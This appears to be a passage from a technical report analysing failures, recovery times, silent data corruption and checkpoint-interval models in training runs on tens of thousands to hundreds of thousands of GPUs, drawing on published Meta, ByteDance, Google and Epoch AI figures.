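The stalls that Salpekar and colleagues measured add up to nearly five minutes, but they put the total at about three, compared with 10 for a full restart. The total is close to three minutes only without the 90 seconds caused by the power software and the bug. They had found solutions for both problems but had not yet repeated the test at full size.

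They assume that repairing the replica still takes 10 minutes, so the job runs on 11 replicas for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80% effective training time

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%, but its result of 80% is correct for 11/12. The measured stalls give about 72%. A failure would therefore lose roughly 3.6 to 5 minutes' worth of full-speed training.

This saving depends on the fault staying inside one replica. If the 12 replicas were spread evenly over the four buildings, losing a building would remove three of them. The design allows the other nine to continue, but Meta's full-size test covered the loss of only one replica.

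### The source of the 18-minute figure

It is unclear where the 18 minutes came from. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the figure to "estimates from our studies" in one place and to "production data" in another, and they do not say how many failures it is based on. Scaling up the interruption rate of their own 32,000-GPU job gives a stop only about every 50 minutes.

The figure may be a projection from an older cluster. The 98,304 GPUs in the replica test would have a failure every 18.0 minutes at the rate Kokolis and colleagues measured on Meta's larger research cluster, 6.5 failures per 1,000 hosts per day. The match could be a coincidence, but a projection would fit the word "estimates" and explain why the figure is so much worse than the newer job's rate.

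The true interval could still be shorter than 50 minutes. A job that spans several buildings depends on more network equipment, and new clusters are often unreliable at first. At the rate Meta reported for its Muse Wonder runs on Prometheus, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes.

The table applies Meta's 10-minute restart and 3-minute stall to all three intervals. For the full restart, it leaves out the time spent detecting the failure and redoing lost work, as Meta's own calculation does.

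| Source of the failure rate | Minutes between failures | Effective time, full restart | Effective time, replica recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues' figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 | 44% | 80% |
| Muse Wonder runs on Prometheus | 28 | 64% | 87% |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 50 | 80% | 93% |

Recovery by replica is better in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 36 percentage points to 13. The case against synchronous training at this size is therefore much weaker if the 50-minute figure is right. The time lost at each stop is stronger evidence than the 44% figure because Meta measured it on a job of the relevant size.

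### Whether losing replicas harms the model

When a replica drops out, the remaining ones train on less data per step, which could affect the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs by training models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. They began killing replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest case they report, three replicas failed together twice in 11,000 steps and stayed out for 4,000 steps each time.

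The models' prediction errors and their scores on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text fluctuated for a while, and more when three replicas were missing. By the end, they were indistinguishable from those of a model trained without failures. Scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working reduced the fluctuations.

These results are less reassuring about frequent absences than about long ones. With a failure every 18 minutes and steps of 20 seconds, a replica would drop out about every 54 steps. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google simulated failures less than a minute apart, the rate expected on 1.2 million chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight separate groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. In PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama*, engineers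 caused a failure about every 15 seconds, and training continued through 1,200 of them without checkpoints.

Each of these methods let training continue, but none of the quality tests used a model close in size to the one in Meta's full-size test, which had several trillion parameters. Meta ran that test too briefly to judge the quality of a finished model.

### ByteDance's standby machines and checkpoints

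Wan and colleagues measured how quickly ByteDance could restart jobs on up to 16,384 GPUs. They made five changes to the training code at each job size and compared two ways of applying them. One put the whole job back in the scheduler's queue, and the other kept the machines and their software in place.

| GPUs | Requeue the whole job | Update in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds |
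| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |

ByteDance took nearly 13 minutes to requeue a job on 16,384 GPUs, longer than Meta took to restart one on 98,000. This is probably because ByteDance's requeued job had to rebuild the software environment on every machine. The 65-second figure applies only when no machine has failed.

ByteDance keeps hot spares to replace failed machines, and these have already passed health checks and have the software installed. Wan and colleagues simulated losing one or more machines, up to the number of spares, and also simulated the 32-host switch failure described earlier. They report that the spares made recovery up to 10.87 times faster. But this is a weighted average in which the switch failure counts for only 1%, so it is weak evidence about sabotage of a switch.

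ByteDance also reduced rework by saving a checkpoint after every step. Each save stopped training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with about 7 to 13 seconds using a standard method, and training kept more than 99% of its normal speed. Each host copies its part of the model to its own main memory while the GPUs are computing, then sends a backup to another host when the network is idle. ByteDance often removes a whole group of suspect machines at once, so it keeps each backup outside the host's group.

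Saving a checkpoint at every step reduces rework to seconds if the latest checkpoint is usable. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults, argues that frequent checkpoints make diagnosis the main bottleneck. The operator still has to find the faulty part and a checkpoint from before the fault did any damage.

### Injected hangs as a test of diagnosis

Meta tested its diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. Every failure made the job hang. Salpekar and colleagues report that the tool identified the correct server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 33 or so, it produced a short list that included the faulty server. Usually, an exchange between two GPUs had failed and the tool could not determine whether the sender or the receiver was at fault.

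This is strong evidence that Meta can quickly locate a server that stops responding. It is weaker evidence for other faults, because the tool traces which GPUs are waiting for one another. A machine that returns wrong answers on time doesn't keep other GPUs waiting, which is probably why the numerical errors in the 32,000-GPU job took so long to trace. A saboteur who knew how the tool worked could choose a fault it was not designed to find.

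Wan and colleagues used real incidents, rather than injected faults, to compare ByteDance's system with stress tests, a common way to find faulty machines. After a CUDA error, the stress tests alone took 518 seconds, while ByteDance's system takes an average of 93 seconds to restart training once it has located the fault. The stress tests never found mistakes in the engineers' own code, but ByteDance's system could recover from them by returning to an earlier version of the code.

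### Recovery on the same machine

Some recent systems try to avoid most of the restart. Leto (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) builds on the observation that when a training program crashes, the GPU and the data in its memory are often still usable. A separate program holds the model in GPU memory, so the model survives the crash. A second copy of the training program, already connected to the other GPUs, waits on the same machine and takes over.

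They tested Leto on clusters of 6 and 72 A100 GPUs by killing one training process every 10 minutes. The table gives the recovery times for a model with 49 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. (Leto's total differs from the sum of its parts because of rounding.)

| Method | Starting up | Repeating lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in memory | 59 seconds | 68 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Checkpoints in memory and a prepared spare machine | 35 seconds | 53 seconds | 88 seconds |
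| Leto | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |

Leto is this fast only when the hardware still works. If a machine needs repair or replacement, Leto has to use an ordinary checkpoint. In a test on a smaller model with equal numbers of both kinds of failure, recovery took 11 seconds on average when the hardware was usable and 57 seconds when it was not. Physical sabotage would usually require the slower recovery.

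Kim and colleagues also simulated a cluster of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes. Leto kept effective training time above 95% when every failure left the hardware usable. When every failure made the hardware unusable, it performed slightly worse than checkpoints with a prepared spare. Failures were easy to detect in the tests on real GPUs, because a monitor detected each killed process within a second.

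Most of these systems have been tested only by their designers, who also choose the faults and the comparison methods. For example, a Tsinghua University team reports in *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that it cut recovery time on 128 GPUs from about 1,000 seconds to 29. But the slowest method in Kim and colleagues' table took only 127 seconds on 64 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues appear to count the standard software's 10-minute wait before it detects a failure and the time needed to install software on a new machine. Much of their improvement therefore comes from using a slow baseline, and a well-run cluster may already recover faster than that.

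Meta's measurements are the best guide to how much time a large run loses to one interruption, even though Meta was testing its own design. They come from a job on 98,000 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues disclosed the bug and the unexpected delays that made the result worse than they had hoped.

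## Errors that raise no alarm: silent data corruption and slow hardware

Most of the interruptions counted so far began when something stopped working, but faulty hardware can also keep running. It may return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC), or it may run slowly and hold up every other chip. These faults make up a small share of recorded incidents but can waste more time than a crash, because the run continues and the damage grows until someone notices. Any checkpoint saved in the meantime may be corrupted.

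Before a job can resume after silent corruption, engineers must find a checkpoint saved before the first wrong result, which may not be the latest one. The usual warning sign, a jump in the model's loss, is unreliable. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, simulated faults in training jobs at ByteDance and found that monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the first error. At 20 seconds a step, the pace of Meta's job on about 100,000 GPUs, a 127-step delay means discarding 42 minutes of training, plus the steps between the last good checkpoint and the first error.

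One wrong value can also spread through the whole model. The chips combine their gradients at every step, so a bad gradient from one host changes the weights on every host. Wan and colleagues point out that this hides where the error began.

### One case every few million GPU-hours

Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google's first Gemini report estimated one such event every week or two. Neither figure can include corruption that nobody noticed.

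*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller count, because its system checked ByteDance's training jobs while they ran. In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 cases on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. Other tests found one faulty GPU that the system had missed.

| Run and events counted | Events | Accelerator-hours per event |
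|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, stops attributed to SDC | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and SDC | 37 | 1.5 million |
| The same job, faulty hosts | 7 | 8 million |
| ByteDance, all cases found | 18 | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance, cases with a visible failure | 3 | 12 million |
| Gemini 1.0, assuming two to eight pods | one every 1–2 weeks | 1.4–11 million |

At ByteDance's overall rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have a case about every eight days, and one on 100,000 GPUs every 19 hours. Llama 3's unexpected stops of all kinds were almost 40 times as frequent per GPU. The rate also depends on how long the operator has been looking for cases. ByteDance found 13 of its 18 cases in the first half of the period and five in the second, after it had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

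While training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and about 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, which is roughly one confirmed error per 6,700 steps. These repeats account for only a small part of the 4.5% of steps that were replays or rollbacks.

### Seven hosts and 37 interruptions

The 37 numerical interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from only seven hosts, which Salpekar and colleagues needed hours to days to find. The job must have kept running during much of the search, because seven one-day investigations would have taken 168 hours, about twice the time the job lost to all 678 interruptions. If the engineers restarted the job before finding the bad host, that would also explain why each host caused about five interruptions on average.

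In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in one layer, inside a single expert (one of the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model). Because the damage was confined to one place, the engineers could use the parameters' position in the model to find the server responsible for them. They then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

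ByteDance's engineers saw the loss jump for no obvious reason. They restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of those runs, at different steps. A bug in the code would normally make it jump at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware and took the affected hosts out of service.

Silent corruption can also look like an ordinary software crash. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a GPU miscounted how much data to send to each expert, and the job crashed later when the sizes did not match. The error message pointed to correct code. Published tables of failure causes may therefore list some silent corruption as software bugs.

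Testing new hardware catches only some of these faults. Of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. Temperature readings, clock speeds and counts of memory errors all looked normal. Rebooting can also hide a fault. After Lei and colleagues rebooted one faulty GPU, it passed every test, but the corruption returned a month later.

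The two ByteDance teams disagree about whether memory causes silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes protect memory, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one bit of a stored number changed without triggering the correction. Both samples are small, so memory is probably a rare cause.

### Training on hosts known to be faulty

The production cases show how engineers found corruption, but not what happens if they miss it. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this using 15 hosts that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy host and trained identical models on both, using software that made every healthy host produce exactly the same result, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

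They measured the errors at three levels:

- Within the model's layers, the worst host got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while several others erred on fewer than one value in a billion. Three hosts made no errors in this test. The errors often came in bursts.
- Within a single training step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size.
- Over a longer stretch of training from scratch, the loss stayed nearly identical to that of the healthy hosts, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart.

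The drift was probably less harmful than it looks. One host made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model drifted about as fast as models on hosts with far more errors. A tiny error is enough to send training down a different path, which may lead to an equally good model. When the team adapted an existing 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty hosts produced models about as accurate as those from healthy hosts. Their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order.

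The one clear exception was a reading-comprehension task, where the loss jumped on several faulty hosts but usually recovered. On one host it jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the model trained on a healthy host.

Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on one faulty host, which makes the effects larger than they would be in a job with thousands of healthy hosts. But their measurements slowed the chips down, which made errors less frequent, and their runs from scratch may have been too short for a jump in the loss to appear. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, relates the damage to the stability of training and the size of the model, among other factors, so results from one small model may not apply to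 a larger one.

### Which errors training absorbs

Fifteen hosts cannot cover the full range of faults. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and two universities, simulated faults in the circuits of an H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training small language models of 124 million and 355 million parameters, completing 7,664 training runs in total.

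Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the normal score for predicting text. This range can't be used to estimate how often a real run would survive, because the researchers chose how many runs received each kind of fault.

The frequency of the errors mattered most. Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer left the final score unchanged, while those in 5% or more could worsen it. Errors early in training did more harm than later ones. Most errors in the gradients for the model's weights did little harm because averaging across GPUs diluted them. Errors in calculations earlier in a step did more damage because they spread on the faulty GPU before averaging.

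The number format affected how a run failed. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Format | Score unchanged | Score changed | Run crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8, an 8-bit number format, as the most resilient because the runs that didn't crash had nearly normal scores, even though FP8 runs crashed most often. That ranking makes sense if the goal is to limit lost time, because a crash sends the job back to a recent checkpoint, whereas a run that finishes with a worse model may have wasted weeks.

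A standard safeguard skips the update if the loss is not a valid number. This prevented many crashes, but some runs degraded while every number stayed valid. Even some models with nearly normal prediction scores did worse on tests of reading and reasoning. These models were small, but the result suggests that a run shouldn't be judged by its loss alone.

### Finding the fault by repeating the work

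The most direct test for silent corruption is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Healthy chips that do the same arithmetic in the same order should agree to the last bit. Large training jobs don't normally guarantee identical results, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can change from run to run. ByteDance fixes the order. Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%.

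Their system, SDCHunter, starts when engineers see something suspicious, such as a jump in the loss:

1. It divides the job's copies of the model into two halves, loads the same checkpoint into both and gives them the same data.
2. Both halves repeat fewer than 100 steps. The system computes a short fingerprint of the results that each group of GPUs passes on.
3. It compares the fingerprints to find the group that differs. If it can't tell which half is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines.
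4. The operator removes the suspect group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.
5. Away from the main job, the system compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer until it finds the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.

The job can resume within an hour, and finding the exact GPU takes less than another hour, whereas diagnosis used to take days. The fingerprints slow the repeated steps by less than 4%. ByteDance has used the system to find 40 faulty GPUs.

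Rare errors are much harder to reproduce. If a GPU goes wrong in one repeat out of 1,000, engineers need about 1,000 repeats to see it once. Zheng and colleagues estimate the cost of one faulty GPU with older methods, as a share of the computing needed for a full training run:

| How often the error appears | Retraining | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 0.020% | 0.29% |
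| 1% | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 290% |

They call the retraining figures optimistic. The last figure is probably too low, because it doesn't rise even though the error takes ten times as many steps to appear. In a 60-day run, 1.5% is about 22 hours.

SDCHunter identified every confirmed faulty GPU in ByteDance's records and 91% of simulated faults. But some of the real GPUs went wrong in only one of 100 million repeats, and 100 steps could easily miss a fault that rare. The longer tests outside the main job probably helped it identify all the confirmed faulty GPUs.

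### Checking during training

Lei and colleagues take a different approach and check calculations continuously. Training software already does some calculations twice to save memory, so their system, Aegis, compares the two results at little extra cost. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, it uses a checksum. If C is the product of matrices A and B, then adding up each row of C should give the same answer as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

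C × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones. For n × n matrices, the full product takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes only about n².

Training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding means the two sides of a checksum comparison rarely match exactly, even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum method and could not make it reliable. Aegis uses the more precise totals that the GPU keeps before rounding. If a result still looks suspicious, Aegis repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

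In production, Aegis slowed training by 0.86%, or 12 minutes a day. ByteDance checks only a sample of the matrix calculations; in tests with fuller checking, the slowdown reached 2.6%. With one case every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, the 0.86% slowdown adds up to about 100 minutes of lost training per case found. That is worthwhile if an unnoticed case would waste hours or days, though some cases would have done no harm.

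Ma and colleagues instead propose adding an extra copy of the model that repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step. In a job with 12 regular copies, like Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, the extra one would use a thirteenth of the hardware, or about 8%. Standard stress tests don't slow training, but they miss many faults. Of eight faulty machines that had passed ByteDance's screening, the manufacturer's tests caught two and Aegis caught all eight.

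Data corruption takes little computation to repair if it is detected early. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) simulated faults in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating only the latest step was enough to limit the damage. The operator still has to remove the GPU, because every fault that Aegis found recurred on the same device, seconds to days later.

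### How one slow chip delays the rest

Some defective GPUs run slowly as well as producing wrong results. Zheng and colleagues tested one that took 50 times as long as normal for one type of calculation. More often, a slow chip or network link gives correct results but makes the other chips wait.

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four GPUs that pass data around a ring. If the first GPU sends its data late, the second has nothing to pass on, so the third and then the fourth must wait too. All four finish late, at the same time. Each GPU in a large job belongs to several such groups, so a delay can spread through the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

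Every GPU then appears slow, which makes the cause hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues look for the GPU that spends the least time in these exchanges, because the slow GPU arrives last and can start at once, after the healthy ones have been waiting for it. Mycroft, which ByteDance has used since October 2024, tracks the data inside each exchange. It detects a problem within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identifies the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60% of cases.

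ByteDance recorded 442 drops in training speed in three months, or about five a day across all its jobs, but small slowdowns may go unrecorded. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion and notes that hardware faults can last much longer.

In a simulation of 16 GPUs, Ferrero and colleagues cut the capacity of one GPU's link by 50% to 88%, and the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link. The effect on training depends on how much of each step the exchange takes up. If it takes up 20% and a link falls to half speed, the exchange takes twice as long and each step takes 20% longer. Over 72 minutes, the run would lose 12 minutes of progress, as much as it loses in many full stops, but no interruption would be recorded.

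### Unstable links

Network links can also fail and recover within moments, which engineers call flapping. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection that a cluster of 20,000 GPUs would have a flap every 3 hours, one of 200,000 GPUs every 12 minutes, and one of 3 million every 48 seconds. These figures were calculated from an assumed 300,000 hours between flaps for each optical part, not measured on a cluster. The Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 GPUs, had a network-related stop only every 37 hours. Either most flaps are too short to stop a job or the projection is too high.

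The figures for permanent failures are firmer. Borrill cites a rate from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of 0.057% a month for links between hosts and their network switches. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one link per GPU would lose about two links a day. Switches and cables stopped Llama 3's training 35 times, which works out to about 0.12% per GPU per month. This rate is higher, but it also covers the switches and the rest of the network.

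A link inside a host can also slow down sharply without reporting an error. Borrill describes PCIe connections that fall to less than a twelfth of their full rate when they fail to adjust to a poor signal. The connection still appears to work, so an operator has to check its speed regularly to notice. Borrill gives no figure for how often this happens. His company is developing a competing link technology, so he has an interest in emphasising the weaknesses of existing links.

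## Predicting lost time from failure rate, checkpoint interval and restart time

A short formula estimates how much time a run will lose, given its failure rate, checkpoint interval and restart time. Engineers have used versions of it for more than fifty years to decide how often to save checkpoints. It works well when interruptions are rare but becomes unreliable when recovery takes up much of the time between them.

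### The basic model

Suppose a job runs on N accelerators and each one fails at a rate of r per hour. If any failure stops the job, the average time between stops is:

M = 1 ÷ (N × r)

At each stop the job stands still for a time D, which covers detection, diagnosis and restart. With a checkpoint every T hours, rework takes another T/2 on average. The job also pauses for a time S whenever it saves. The share of time lost is therefore:

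lost share = S/T + T/(2M) + D/M

The three terms are saving, rework and downtime. S includes only the time when training pauses. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024), a note from Nvidia, explains that a full save on a large system takes several minutes in the background but typically pauses training for only seconds.

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

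−S/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2 × S × M)

At this interval, the job loses as much time to saving as to rework, and together they take up a fraction √(2S/M) of its time. Downtime doesn't affect the choice of interval, because each stop lasts D however often the job saves.

Young (1974) derived this result in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. He noted that people at the time usually followed rules of thumb with little justification. On an IBM computer he knew, a job ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, so the best checkpoint interval was 21 minutes.

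Using a checkpoint interval far from the best one wastes little extra time. BLOOM's training run took 40 seconds to save a checkpoint and lost a GPU once or twice a week, for which the formula gives an interval of 1.4 to 1.9 hours. The engineers saved every three hours and lost at most about half a percentage point more of the run's time than they would have with the best interval.

### When the approximation fails

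The formula assumes that both the checkpoint interval and the downtime are much shorter than the time between stops. Otherwise, a job may fail several times before it reaches its next checkpoint, or fail again while it is restarting. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for both at Los Alamos National Laboratory. If failures arrive at random, his model gives:

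total time ÷ computing time = (M/T) × e^(D/M) × (e^((T+S)/M) − 1)

Daly compared this with simulated runs that needed 500 hours of computing, 5 minutes for each save and 10 minutes for each restart. With a day between failures, the simple model was accurate. With 15 minutes between failures, the fuller model still matched the simulations, but the simple model did not. In the second case, at the best checkpoint interval of 9.1 minutes, the fuller formula gives a total run time of about 2,500 hours, and Daly's version of the simple model gives about 1,650.

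The simple formula works much better for choosing an interval than for predicting the loss. Daly found that a slightly adjusted version, which subtracts S from the interval, adds at most 4.4% to the total time, provided the operator sets the interval equal to M when a save takes more than about half of M.

Later formulas differ on whether downtime should affect the checkpoint interval. Saxena and colleagues lengthen the interval when restarts are slow, while *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shortens it. In Daly's fuller model, restart time has no effect. The results differ because the models define time between failures differently. Saxena and colleagues exclude recovery, whereas the 2013 formula includes it. With an hour between failures, 30-second saves and 16-minute restarts, the formulas give intervals from 6.6 to 9.2 minutes. The choice of formula changes the combined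 loss from saving and rework by about 0.2 percentage points, so it hardly matters in practice.

### The same job on 16,384 and 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a job is interrupted once every 50,000 GPU-hours, close to the rate for Llama 3. Each save pauses training for 10 seconds, detection and diagnosis take one minute, and a restart takes six minutes. The last column of the table uses the 10-minute restart that Meta measured on 98,000 GPUs.

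| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs, slower restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between stops | 183 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 7.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Lost to saving | 2.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Lost to rework | 2.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Lost to downtime | 3.8% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Effective time, simple formula | 92% | 66% | 53% |
| Effective time, Daly's formula | 92% | 71% | 62% |

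The two formulas agree for the smaller job, but the simple formula overstates the loss for the larger one because it counts a full recovery for every failure, including those that occur while the job is already recovering.

Downtime becomes the largest loss as runs grow because it rises faster than the other losses. A job with six times as many GPUs stops six times as often, so downtime takes up six times the share of its running time even if each restart is no slower. The share lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, as long as the operator shortens the checkpoint interval to suit the higher failure rate.

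Faster saving has limited benefit for large jobs because it doesn't reduce downtime. On 100,000 GPUs, cutting the pause for each save from 10 seconds to 1 would reduce the share of time lost to saving and rework from 10.5% to 3.3%.

The formula can also give an interval too short to use. In their model of Meta's clusters, Quirk and colleagues assume that a save pauses training for only 50 milliseconds. With a stop every half hour, the formula gives a best interval of 13 seconds, less than one 20-second training step on Meta's job of about 100,000 GPUs. They assume an interval of 250 seconds instead. The formula leaves out the time and network capacity needed to copy a checkpoint in the background.

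### Kokolis and colleagues' estimator

Kokolis and colleagues use a similar formula to predict the effective training time of jobs on Meta's research clusters. For a job that never waits in the scheduler's queue, it reduces to:

effective time ≈ 1 − (hosts × failures per host per day) × (D + T/2)

D and T are in days. The formula leaves out the time spent saving, and a longer version adds queueing.

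On the larger cluster, which had 6.5 failures per 1,000 hosts per day, a job with hourly checkpoints and 5 minutes of downtime would have an effective time of 96% on 2,048 GPUs and 68% on 16,384. On 131,072 GPUs, the result is −159%, which is meaningless as a share of time but is a sign that the checkpoint interval is far too long. The job would fail every 14 minutes and rarely reach its next checkpoint. By Daly's formula, the run would take about 27 times as long as the computation itself.

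Kokolis and colleagues found that the estimator agreed with simulated jobs to within about 5%, even on 8,000 GPUs. Their comparison with real jobs is a weaker test, because they had to assume how often the jobs saved checkpoints and how long restarts took.

The AIH Training Team's *MoFa* (2025) extends the estimator to include the time taken to save checkpoints and different kinds of recovery. On a cluster with thousands of GPUs, about 30% of failures needed only a restart of the affected processes, which took 141 seconds on average. About 60% needed some of the job's machines replaced, which took 262 seconds, and the other 10% needed a restart of the whole job, which took 307 seconds. The average across all failures is just under four minutes. The team reports more than 97% accuracy for its model, but that figure comes from comparing predicted and actual training speed, so it does not test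 the predictions about failures.

### Epoch AI's case that failures will not limit training

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the basic model to estimate how large a training run could become before failures made it impractical. It assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and uses Llama 3's largest model as an example. A checkpoint of that model holds 4,860 gigabytes, so Meta's storage could write it in about 2.4 seconds. The best checkpoint interval is then 4 minutes, and the run loses 2.1% of its time.

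Epoch AI estimates the limit on cluster size by keeping the model the same and adding GPUs until the average time between failures is as short as the time a save takes. With saves of about 2.5 seconds, this happens at around 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its 4 gigabytes of data into the memory of four others, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. A larger cluster would normally train a larger model, so it would have more data to save but also more network capacity to move it. If the model grows with the cluster in this way, Epoch AI puts the limit at 94 billion GPUs or more, and it concludes that failures will not constrain training.

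Epoch AI also considers spare machines. A cluster of a million GPUs has 125,000 hosts, and about 20 would fail every hour. If replacing a host takes a day, an average of 480 would be out of service at once, and spares equal to 0.4% of the cluster would cover them.

Epoch AI's formula for lost time has terms for saving checkpoints and redoing lost work, but none for downtime. Epoch AI does describe recovery as a source of lost time, and estimates that loading a checkpoint would take Llama 3 about five minutes. Including those five minutes would raise the lost time from 2.1% to 4.9%, so the missing term is larger than the other two combined, even on 16,384 GPUs.

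### Adding restart time to Epoch AI's argument

Downtime affects the limit far more than it affects the result for Llama 3. When a save takes as long as the average gap between failures, Epoch AI's more exact model gives an effective time of 37%. By Daly's formula, a restart as long as that gap also limits effective time to 37%, even if saving and rework take no time. The table shows how many GPUs it takes for the save or restart time to equal the gap.

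| What takes as long as the gap between failures | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Saving to memory, 0.32 seconds | 560 million |
| Saving to storage, 2.5 seconds | 70 million |
| Restart of 5.1 minutes, Epoch AI's loading estimate | 590,000 |
| Restart of 10 minutes, as Meta measured | 300,000 |
| Restart that slows as the job grows | about 220,000 |

The last row uses restart tests by Salpekar and colleagues, in which reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 of the 600 seconds needed to restart the largest job. If reconnection time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs and the other 400 seconds stay fixed, a restart on 220,000 GPUs takes about 14 minutes, which is also the average time between failures. In the tests, loading the checkpoint, which Epoch AI expected to need the most bandwidth, hardly slowed as the job grew.

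Meta's Prometheus site already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so this limit is relevant to existing clusters, but it applies only to a single job that stops completely at every failure.

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about such jobs. It projects a failure every 5 minutes on 600,000 GPUs and a restart that could take more than an hour. The restart would take that long only if every part of Meta's 10-minute restart grew with the job. If only the reconnection time grew, the restart would take about 27 minutes. With either restart time, the job would almost always fail again before it finished restarting, so ordinary synchronous training would not work at that size.

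One proposed solution is to give each group of GPUs extra shares of the data that normally belong to other groups. When a group fails, the remaining groups process its share and the job continues. The system changes the order of each group's work after failures, so it rarely has to process all the extra shares. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40–50% less time than with full duplication of the work.

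However, the method needs two to three times the normal computation, so it makes sense only if the run would otherwise lose more than half its time. Lee, Chen and colleagues also treat the delay after each failure as negligible, based on a report that older systems with hundreds of nodes could drop a failed member in tens of milliseconds. But when Meta killed one replica of its 98,000-GPU job, the other replicas stalled for minutes.

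Epoch AI's narrower claim, that saving checkpoints will not limit training, holds up under this test. On a million GPUs with 0.32-second saves, saving and rework would together take about 6% of the time. The broader claim holds only if most failures leave the rest of the job running. A million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, so the whole job would have to stop for less than 18 seconds per failure to keep stalls below 10% of its time. Meta's replica system would be too slow even with the 90-second stalls that Salpekar and colleagues expect after their fixes. Google's method for Gemini 2.5, which paused for tens of seconds, comes close. Training in separate groups that do not wait for one another could meet the requirement, but so far the evidence at this size comes from simulations.

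### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that failures are independent, but Young knew that they tend to cluster because engineers wrongly think they have fixed a fault. His interval is still a reasonable choice, since *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that it works approximately for other patterns of failure. The predicted loss is an average, so the loss in a bad week can be much higher. The formula also does not predict single events that disable hundreds of hosts.

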